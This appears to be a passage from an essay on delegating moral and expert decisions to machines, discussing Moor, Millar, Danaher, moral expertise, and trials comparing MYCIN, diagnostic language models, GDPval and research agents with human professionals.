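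Language models can now write fluent judgments, which exposes a weakness in Moor's test. If a program can produce equally persuasive arguments for a two-year sentence and a six-year one, a persuasive judgment is poor evidence that the sentence is right. A clever judge can also argue for either sentence, but an appeal court can check whether her reasons fit her decisions in other cases. The court could test a program more thoroughly by changing a detail that should make no difference, such as the burglar's name, and running the case again.

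Moor also asks whether people should keep some decisions for themselves even when computers are competent to make them. He considers and rejects three rules, under which computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans make better, or that humans cannot override. His reason is that following these rules could sometimes have much worse consequences than breaking them. He argues against the third by imagining that computers drive far more safely than people do and that accidents soar whenever a passenger takes over. There would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing the override. Moor made this argument for relinquishment more than thirty years before Millar and Kerr.

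Moor kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which should come first. We want computers to work for our ends, so it would be self-defeating to let them change those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at our expense. He thought this would still leave computers plenty to decide, since people rarely change their basic goals.

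Moor's rule would leave computers much less to decide in sentencing than he supposed. Most people want sentences to deter crime, fit the offence and give offenders a chance to reform. These goals hardly change over the decades, but they constantly conflict. A young burglar who has just found a job may deserve a year in prison but be less likely to steal again if he serves none of it. Whoever sentences him has to put one goal first. Moor's rule allows a computer to do this only if humans have already ranked the goals, and legislatures often leave the ranking to the judge.

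Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people can't keep computers out of choosing values, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions.

### The moral decision inside a technical one

Scores that predict reoffending illustrate Johnson's point. Suppose a program labels defendants as high or low risk, and its labels are equally accurate for two groups. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk. The groups differ only in how many people get each label.

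| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Labelled low risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Share of those who do not reoffend that the program labels high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

It seems fair that a "high risk" label means the same thing in both groups, but unfair that someone in group A who would never reoffend is three times as likely to get that label as someone like him in group B. The programmers could make those likelihoods equal, but then the label would mean different things in the two groups.

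American courts have faced this problem with a program called COMPAS. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a 2016 ProPublica report that COMPAS gave false high-risk scores to black defendants more often than to white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that a scoring system can't satisfy every reasonable criterion of fairness at once. A statistician can work out what harm each criterion would cause and to whom, but her training doesn't equip her to decide who ought to bear it.

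Jason Millar, a philosopher and Kerr's co-author, found moral decisions of this kind built into ordinary devices. *Technology as moral proxy* (Millar, 2014) argues that a technology acts as a moral proxy when it provides "material answers to moral questions". In a hospital, a proxy is a person who decides for a patient who can't. *Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) uses this idea to argue against the common view that artefacts are morally neutral and that only their designers and users raise moral questions.

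Millar's main example is the implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it falls into a dangerous rhythm. Most patients want that to happen every time. But a patient who is dying of cancer may prefer a sudden death to several more weeks of pain, and if the device is on, it will shock her anyway. The device's setting determines whether she is revived, a decision that doctors at her bedside would have had to leave to her or the person she had chosen to speak for her. Millar concludes that the device must have an off switch. He also thinks that making patients go through a gatekeeper to change certain settings may be as objectionable as putting a gatekeeper between a patient and her human proxy.

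Hospitals do get such requests. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (Dudzinski, Krishnamurthy and Ford, 2025) discusses a hospice patient who wanted his device deactivated so that it would not prolong his dying. Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a harder case, in which a patient asked to have his defibrillator removed although it had saved his life at least twice. His advisers warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. They judged him competent to decide, but the consultation lasted more than eight months.

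The forecast could not settle whether life with the device was worth having, even if it was right and he believed all of it. Similarly, a trial might show that a new defibrillator recognises dangerous rhythms better than any cardiologist, which would be an excellent reason to let it identify them. Whether it should then shock this particular man is a separate question, and the engineers' skill does not entitle them to answer it for him.

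In *Proxy Prudence*, Millar extends the idea to self-driving cars. When a car has to swerve and every option will hurt someone, Millar suggests asking on whose behalf it acted and on whose behalf it should have acted. If it should have acted for the passenger, then a manufacturer that programs the swerve in advance has made a decision that belonged to her. The parallel with medicine is imperfect because a defibrillator shocks only the person who carries it, while a car may hit a cyclist who never agreed to the passenger's priorities. The public has a better claim than either the passenger or the cyclist to set the rule for such cases.

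### Whether there are moral experts

Even if technical skill doesn't qualify someone to settle moral questions, moral skill might. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have some claim to be experts, because they know the theories, argue carefully and have time to think. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, agree that there are moral experts. They use the philosopher Terrance McConnell's definition, which says that a moral expert knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons for doing.

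Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend this view against several objections. One is that ethics has no objective truths. They answer that people can rank subjective judgements too, as they do in film criticism. Another is that everyone can already tell right from wrong, and they reply that some people are better at it than others. They also don't think moral experts threaten anyone's autonomy, since patients consult doctors and still make up their own minds.

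Their answer to the objection from disagreement is weaker. They say that moral philosophers disagree no more deeply than specialists in other fields, and that a person who gets conflicting advice can consult several of them. But when two cardiologists disagree about a drug, somebody can run a trial, whereas two ethicists may agree on every fact about assisted dying and still disagree about whether to allow it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has similarly argued that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no comparable way to check a supposed moral expert.

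Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe one way to check for moral expertise. A hot-tempered man often reacts in ways he later considers wrong, while his friend's first reactions match what the man himself thinks a few days later. The man has good evidence that his friend's moral judgement is better than his own when he is angry. The example is convincing, but the check is limited because it uses the man's own calmer judgement as the standard. It can't identify an expert whose answers he would still reject after a week's thought, and he would need such an expert if his considered views were wrong.

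### Why moral deference seems worse

People may also have reason not to rely on moral experts even when they can find them. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. She realises that it raises moral questions, but instead of thinking about them she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Most people find this odd, though they would not find it odd if Eleanor took a doctor's word about a drug.

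McGrath calls this *pure* moral deference because Eleanor doesn't lack facts. If she had asked a zoologist whether fish feel pain, then decided for herself not to eat them, she would have relied on an expert in the ordinary way. Much of what people call moral advice is of this kind.

Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of the reasons it is wrong. Without it she can't explain her choice to others or work out what to do about leather shoes. Hills also thinks Eleanor's decision deserves less credit than it would if she had made it for reasons she understood. A patient who takes the right pill without knowing why it works loses nothing comparable.

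Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that doing the right thing matters in morality, as well as understanding. Someone who has good reason to trust an adviser and no time to think may be wise to follow the advice. They add that a person who cares only about improving her own moral understanding is as much at fault as one who doesn't care about it at all.

Their reply is strongest when a decision mainly affects someone else. A man whose doctor must decide whether to keep him on a ventilator wants the decision to be right and cares little whether the doctor earns moral credit. But the reply doesn't justify a judge in deferring, because the burglar is entitled to reasons as well as a fair sentence. A judge who could say only that a reliable adviser had recommended six years couldn't explain to him why it wasn't four.

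### A machine as moral adviser

Rodríguez-López and Rueda think that a machine could be a moral expert without anyone having to defer to it. Their example is SocrAI, a conversational assistant that the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers had proposed but nobody had yet put into use. When a user brings it a moral problem, SocrAI supplies relevant facts, asks what she means by a vague term, points out faulty reasoning and tests whether her view is ethically plausible, but it never tells her what she ought to do.

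An earlier proposal, the Artificial Moral Advisor of Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, gives the user advice based on her own values. Rodríguez-López and Rueda prefer SocrAI because they think the Artificial Moral Advisor leaves its users too passive. For them, it is enough that SocrAI helps the user understand ethics, which meets the second half of McConnell's definition. They don't claim that SocrAI would itself understand ethics.

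That half of the definition is easy to meet. A good list of questions might meet it, much as a calculator meets Millar and Kerr's test for expertise. Neutrality is a more serious problem. Rodríguez-López and Rueda say that SocrAI would not favour any substantive ethical position, and they rely on this to protect users who disagree with one another. But suppose a woman asks whether she should give up her job to look after her father, who is becoming confused. The assistant can begin with his fear of care homes or with the pension she would lose. It can't raise everything at once, and what it raises first may well affect her decision. Rating a machine's moral advice above a human's wouldn't show that the advice was neutral, since people may just have liked hearing their own opinion.

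An assistant like SocrAI is still a good idea for a decision that can wait, because the user can examine each argument, and a sound argument remains sound when it comes from a machine. It would be little use to the physician in the emergency, because her few minutes would run out before the dialogue had got far.

### Acting for the right reasons

Other philosophers deny that machines can take part in ethics in any serious sense. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. He draws on Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person and not just for anyone in the same situation. Sparrow also thinks that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life the speaker has led, and a machine has led no such life. The woman with the confused father, for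 example, might listen to a friend who had given up a career to nurse a parent, but be offended to hear the same words from someone who had never looked after anybody.

This argument is persuasive about her decision, which is partly about what kind of daughter she wants to be, but much less so about public decisions. If two judges would give the same burglar different sentences because of their own life histories, most people would call that a fault in the system. Judges and triage officers are supposed to decide as anyone in their position should, so a machine's inability to decide as a particular person is no objection to delegating these decisions to it.

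Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in 2015, mainly against autonomous weapons. They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, and conclude that machines can't replicate it. Like the Dreyfuses' objection to expert systems, this applies most directly to machines that run on explicit rules. They also argue that even if a machine made the same decisions as a good person, or better ones, it could not make them for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Even if he obeys every rule of war and shoots only legitimate targets, there is still something wrong with sending him.

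Comparing a machine to a soldier who acts from hatred isn't quite fair to the machine, which may have no reasons at all rather than bad ones. An army might prefer a weapon without motives to a man with hateful ones. The soldier's hatred is also a good reason to expect crimes from him later, which may explain part of the unease. Purves and his colleagues claim only that a machine's decisions are deficient in at least one respect, and saving enough lives could make up for that.

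The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* takes a related view, arguing that a computer could know only superficially that torture is wrong, because it has never felt pain. It concludes that the problem with computers' decisions is that they are "of a fundamentally different nature" from ours, not that they will be morally worse. A person harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent has wronged him. Texas A&M's *The ethics of AI* (2025) reports that the philosopher Martin Peterson likewise holds that AI can mimic human decisions but can't make moral choices, though people can align it with values such as fairness.

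How much it matters that a machine doesn't disapprove of anyone depends on the decision. A speeding camera doesn't need to disapprove of the drivers it catches. But a prison sentence is meant to show the offender that the community condemns what he did, and a program can't do that on its own because it condemns nothing. A judge could announce a sentence that a program had worked out, but she would have to be willing to defend it.

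### What professionals owe vulnerable people

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, argues for human lawyers on grounds that don't depend on what goes on inside a machine. She criticizes *The Future of the Professions* (2015), in which Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that technology should make expertise cheaper and more widely available. When people object that they trust professionals for their character, the Susskinds answer, "Our primary need is only for a reliable outcome."

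Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, replies that this is true of experts in general but leaves out what is special about professionals. A climber who trusts a mountain guide with her life may be as vulnerable as a lawyer's client, but the client is vulnerable in a different way. A man accused of murder may find that everyone he meets sees only a murderer, and he can lose the sense that he has any say in who he is. A lawyer who treats him as a child or as a file makes this worse. Delacroix thinks such treatment threatens moral equality, the idea that people have equal worth whatever their status. Professionals therefore have a duty to protect it, and reliable results alone don't fulfil that duty.

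She accepts some uses of computers in law. She sees little harm in automating parking fines, if the system is transparent and accountable. She also welcomes an app that tells people what severance pay they can claim, but thinks it should direct them to human advice, because someone who has just lost a job may need more than a correct figure. She worries most about software that relieves lawyers of judgement. Legal problems involve values that are hard to weigh, so lawyers may be tempted to use a program to "pass the moral buck". She fears that if professionals stopped exercising moral judgement, they might lose the ability to notice when society's values ought to change.

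Her example from the courts supports this fear. Researchers built a system that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. If lawyers used such predictions to choose their cases, they would drop the ones likely to fail. But a court often changes its mind only after a series of failed cases has persuaded more and more people that the law is wrong. An accurate predictor could therefore help keep bad law in place, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal this.

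The weak point in Delacroix's argument is the comparison between a machine and a conscientious lawyer. She admits that there is little evidence of growing ethical awareness in the professions, and she quotes G. K. Chesterton's complaint that court officials no longer see the prisoner, only "the usual man in the usual place". Many people can't afford a lawyer, so for them the alternative to an app is no help at all. The Susskinds would accept some loss of moral character in exchange for wider access. Delacroix answers that this loss is avoidable if designers build systems that free professionals to attend to their clients. That would be the best outcome, but it assumes that law firms will use the hours they save to listen to clients rather than to take on more of them. Where they don't, the trade-off the Susskinds describe remains.

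### Handing over tragic choices

John Danaher, another legal scholar, thinks that professionals and officials sometimes carry too much moral responsibility. He is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may have good reason to choose the younger, but she still feels she has failed the older one.

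Danaher uses a comparison from Bernard Williams to explain why this feeling isn't a mistake. When beliefs conflict, evidence can remove one of them completely. A man who thought he was married on a Friday stops believing it once he finds that the date was a Saturday. But a desire can persist after someone has acted against it. Someone who takes a holiday in Aruba instead of a fellowship in New York may go on wishing he had gone to New York. Williams thought obligations are like desires in this way, so even the best choice between conflicting obligations leaves something to regret.

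Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can pretend there was no conflict, make the choice and live with it, or give it to someone else. Giving it to another human often just moves the suffering to that person. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and the work can traumatise the moderators. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher argues that handing it a tragic choice brings the usual benefits of delegation with less suffering. People get this benefit only if they also stop looking for a human to blame for the outcome.

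He acknowledges that delegation has some drawbacks. People who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and companies may present self-interested choices as tragic ones to avoid blame. He would delegate only after open discussion, and only to a system that people have good reason to think reliable and that addresses the moral trade-offs in the choice.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between cancer and heart disease, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle their quarrel over a field. The farmers may be blameless for using an arbitrator even if the way she divides the field can be criticized. But they can ask her to explain her decision,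 and they can complain if she took a bribe. The example shows that people can hand over a hard choice without blame when someone else will answer for it, which a machine can't do.

Danaher's conditions are also in tension with each other. He suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because a transparent one forces everyone to look at the trade-offs and so brings the burden back. Yet he also wants people to be confident that the system engages with those trade-offs. They can't get this confidence from a record of correct answers, since a tragic choice has no clearly correct answer. By Moor's reasoning, they therefore need to see the justification, which an opaque system hides.

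When two claims are equally strong, a lottery gives much of the relief that Danaher wants, and everybody can see how it works. He rightly points out that many public choices aren't like this. A health service that allocates money among dozens of treatments, or donated livers among hundreds of patients, has to weigh claims that differ in many ways. For these choices, a published formula is better than an opaque system. It still spares the doctor on duty from choosing between patients, though the people who wrote the formula bear some responsibility.

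### Advising, applying principles and setting them

A machine can advise a person who makes a moral decision, make the decision itself under principles that humans have set, or decide what the principles should be.

Using a machine for advice is the easiest to justify. A judge might ask a program which precedents she has overlooked, or how her proposed sentence compares with those for similar burglaries, and then assess its arguments herself. The main risk is that she stops assessing them and defers to the program on a moral question while appearing to take advice. Experiments on how people share moral decisions with machines are relevant because of this risk.

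Letting a machine decide under principles set by humans is harder to justify, but a good record counts most here. Once a legislature has defined what makes a criminal sentence correct, people can check how often a program gets it right. But the principles have to be precise enough to determine an answer. Suppose a hospital with one intensive care bed instructs its program to save as many years of life as possible while giving some priority to the sicker patient. The bed would give the sicker patient 10 more years and the other patient 12. If the program multiplies the sicker patient's years by 1.1, she scores 11 and the other patient gets the bed, but if it multiplies them by 1.3, she scores 13 and gets it herself. The hospital's principle doesn't specify which number to use, so a programmer who picks one makes the moral decision for the hospital.

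With a learned system, perhaps nobody picks the number. A program that learns from thousands of past sentences will absorb whatever priorities the judges had, including any that the public has since rejected. Testers can roughly identify these priorities by giving the program pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as whether the burglar has children. A legislature could then approve the priorities or have the developers change them. Without a step like that, the program would apply principles that nobody with the authority to choose them had chosen.

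Moor argued that humans should keep control of the principles themselves because people want computers to serve human ends. Another reason would hold even if a machine's moral judgement were excellent. A brilliant moral philosopher has no right to impose even a good sentencing code on a country, because the people who would live under it are entitled to decide whether to adopt it. She may try to persuade them, and a machine's arguments deserve consideration too. Similarly, the man who wanted his defibrillator removed would still have been entitled to decide for himself, even with the best adviser in the world.

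## Trials that compare machines with human experts

Millar and Kerr's case for delegation depends on the factual claim that a machine gets better average results than the average human expert. Psychologists were testing such claims two decades before MYCIN, using formulas that a clerk could work out on paper.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula each predicted whether a prisoner would break parole or whether a student would do well in college. The clinician thought about each case, while the formula combined a few recorded facts, such as age and earlier offences, in the same way every time. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that allowed a comparison. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

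William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview with the person being assessed. This counts against the assumption, often made by defenders of human oversight, that any extra information a human has will improve her judgement.

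The formulas' advantage is less clear in medical diagnosis, where they seldom beat clinicians outright. The two often differ mainly in their threshold for diagnosing disease, so one misses fewer sick patients while the other wrongly diagnoses fewer healthy ones.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Lange's rule also allows for such cases, since it lets users act on reasons the machine didn't consider. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later reported in a 1989 review that clinicians who were free to make exceptions made too many.

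### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

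The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%.

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 to the best specialist's 50. A single judge could have reversed the order by changing her mind about a few cases. The article's statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the student's low score may largely explain this. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for this disease, but much weaker evidence that it prescribed better.

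The human prescribers could consult any book and take as long as they wanted, which made the design fairer in this respect than that of some recent studies.

The ratings also show how hard it is to score decisions when experts disagree. MYCIN prescribed penicillin for one patient, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. No prescription could have satisfied all eight judges, so a perfect score was impossible.

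Yu and colleagues also checked whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified in each treatable case, a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. MYCIN's prescriptions always passed, as did those of three of the five faculty specialists and of the physicians who had treated the patients, though those physicians often prescribed more drugs than necessary.

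Despite these results, MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as running only in a research setting, and Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to physicians, its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. The program ran on a large shared computer of a kind that few hospitals had, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. It had no link to patients' records, so a busy physician would have had to type the answers to dozens of questions. A higher score against the specialists would have removed none of these obstacles. MYCIN is an early counterexample to the forecast that people will hand over decisions once a machine has been shown to perform well.

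### Language models against physicians

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or program being tested then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only the findings requested. If the published case doesn't mention a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model marks the final diagnosis using a guide that physicians wrote.

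Nori and colleagues also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | 49.3% | $2,745 |
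| o3, a later OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got 41% right. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the system did at least as well on those as on the full set. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gap.

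The comparison still put the physicians at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because a search might have turned up the published case with its answer. But physicians normally look things up and ask colleagues when a case baffles them. All 21 physicians were also generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The study shows that the system is far better at such cases than a generalist working alone from memory, but not that it is better than a hospital.

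Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole teams. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise make the decision. A generalist working alone, if allowed to use the internet, is close to the right comparison for a patient at a remote clinic with one doctor, but not for a patient at a teaching hospital.

Every patient in the set also had something seriously wrong, so the study could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if 1,000 people visit a clinic with a vague complaint and 10 of them have a rare cancer, a program might detect 9 of the 10 but also report the cancer in 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Only 9 of its 59 reports, or about 15%, would be correct. A test of only cancer patients would give the same program a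 score of 90%.

Random selection avoids this problem. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2026, tested OpenAI's o1-preview in six experiments. According to Hoodline (2026), one experiment used 76 randomly selected charts from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The model had only the records available to physicians at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Two experienced internists diagnosed the same patients. Fortune (2026) reports that two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, and favoured the model's.

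This is better evidence about ordinary hospital work than a set of famous puzzles. But two internists are a very small sample for estimating the average expert, and emergency medicine was not their specialty. A model that reads the records also benefits from skilled human work it doesn't have to do, since somebody had to notice that the patient was confused, or that his abdomen was rigid, and decide to write it down.

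In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's system AMIE collected the information itself, interviewing 100 adults by text before their urgent care appointments at a clinic of the same hospital. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's eventual diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%.

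Three clinicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the treatments were appropriate and safe. The humans' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

This result doesn't show that AMIE and the clinicians are equally skilled, because they worked under different conditions. The clinicians received AMIE's interview and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, which may have made their own diagnoses better than they would have been unaided. They could also examine the patient, which put AMIE at a disadvantage. There is no way to tell how much these differences affected the result. A study of 100 patients can also easily miss a modest difference in quality.

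The patients were in some ways easier than a clinic's usual mix. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Participants also needed a computer and had to have English as their primary language. These precautions were sensible in a first study, but they left out people for whom a text interview might go badly.

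### Professional work outside medicine

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned real pieces of their work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document or other product that the professional delivered. The tasks represent seven hours of work on average. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's, without being told which was which.

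Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports 84.9% for that model, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count ties as successes, so a model that equalled the professional every time would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, which means it lost 52.4% of the comparisons and won fewer than it lost. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 69.8% of the comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely. Taken at face value, its score of 84.9% supports the claim that a model beats the typical professional at these tasks, though OpenAI reported the figure itself.

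No more recent score against professionals seems to be public. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship model, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, has run Astra on GDPval tasks, but its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models by Elo ratings, as in chess. A model can raise its rating by beating other models, so its rating doesn't measure how often it would outperform a professional such as an accountant.

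The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's often used long dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A more basic limitation is that GDPval tests tasks rather than whole jobs. Each request contains everything needed to carry it out, whereas a lawyer may spend the first hour finding out what her client really wants. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, confidential personal data or talking to other people, and they found that models did worse when the request gave less context. Writing a sound contract from clear instructions also takes expertise, so the view Collins would take, that these exclusions remove most of what makes someone an expert, goes too far. But a firm that dismissed its lawyers on the strength of GDPval would still need someone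 to work out the instructions, which its lawyers had been doing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, both submitted to a leading conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. An agent is a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers helped to formulate the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

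They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the twelve colleagues whom Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions. But the agents lacked judgement about what their results were worth. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas because of small, weak experiments. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

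A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so the fault wasn't peculiar to one system. The study shows that agents could complete nearly every step of a research project and still not produce research that specialists would accept. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Nobody gave another human researcher six days and the same budget, so the study doesn't compare agents with the average researcher, who might also have failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

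The two studies are compatible because GDPval measures how well a model carries out a task that a professional has already defined, while the research agents had to decide for themselves what was worth doing and when it was done. An organisation that hands over a whole job delegates these decisions as well as the tasks.

### Moral advice against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The dilemmas came from the column's readers. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This result fits an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes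 and colleagues, 2024), in which a representative sample of 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by people on almost every measure.

In the first study, "correct" describes what the participants thought of the advice, and the design could not show whether they were right. When Yu and colleagues asked specialists to rate prescriptions, they could also check whether the drugs would have killed the bacteria. Advice to a newspaper's readers cannot be checked in this way, and McGrath raises the same difficulty about moral experts in general.

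Popularity is also a poor substitute for such a check. Readers in a slaveholding society would have highly rated a columnist who explained, thoughtfully and in good prose, why runaway slaves should be returned. People may also rate advice highly because its tone is warm or because it repeats what they already believe.

Researchers can reduce some of these effects. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study in which researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, so that differences in style would not determine the ratings, and recruited participants with knowledge and experience of ethical decisions. Better judges make the ratings more informative, but the participants were asked which advice was more useful, and useful advice can still be wrong.

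Scoring a machine against professional ethicists doesn't solve the problem either, because ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole frameworks. A machine that matched one of them perfectly would still contradict many others. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would say.

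The ratings show that models can state moral considerations in a way that thoughtful people find helpful. That makes the models more plausible as advisers of the SocrAI kind, whose arguments the user can examine. It doesn't support deferring to them, much less letting them decide.

### What a trial would need to support relinquishment

A hospital that hands a decision over to a machine loses its last chance to catch a mistake before it harms the patient, so it needs to know more than whether the machine outperforms a physician on average.

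A trial should compare the machine alone with a physician who sees the machine's verdict and can overrule it, rather than with an unaided physician, because that is usually the realistic alternative to relinquishing the decision to the machine. The AMIE study came closest, because its clinicians had AMIE's list of diagnoses before they made their own. But they did not see AMIE's treatment plans, and clinicians treated all the patients, so the study couldn't show how patients would have fared if AMIE had decided alone. Experiments on people who use machines are also relevant, but they often compare people aided by a machine with people working alone.

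Even a small difference can matter. In the earlier example, a physician with a good sense of when to intervene raised the machine's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, which is 15 more correct diagnoses per thousand patients. A trial would need about 5,800 patients randomly assigned to each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If a trial of a few hundred patients found no significant difference, that would be very weak evidence that the two arrangements are equally accurate.

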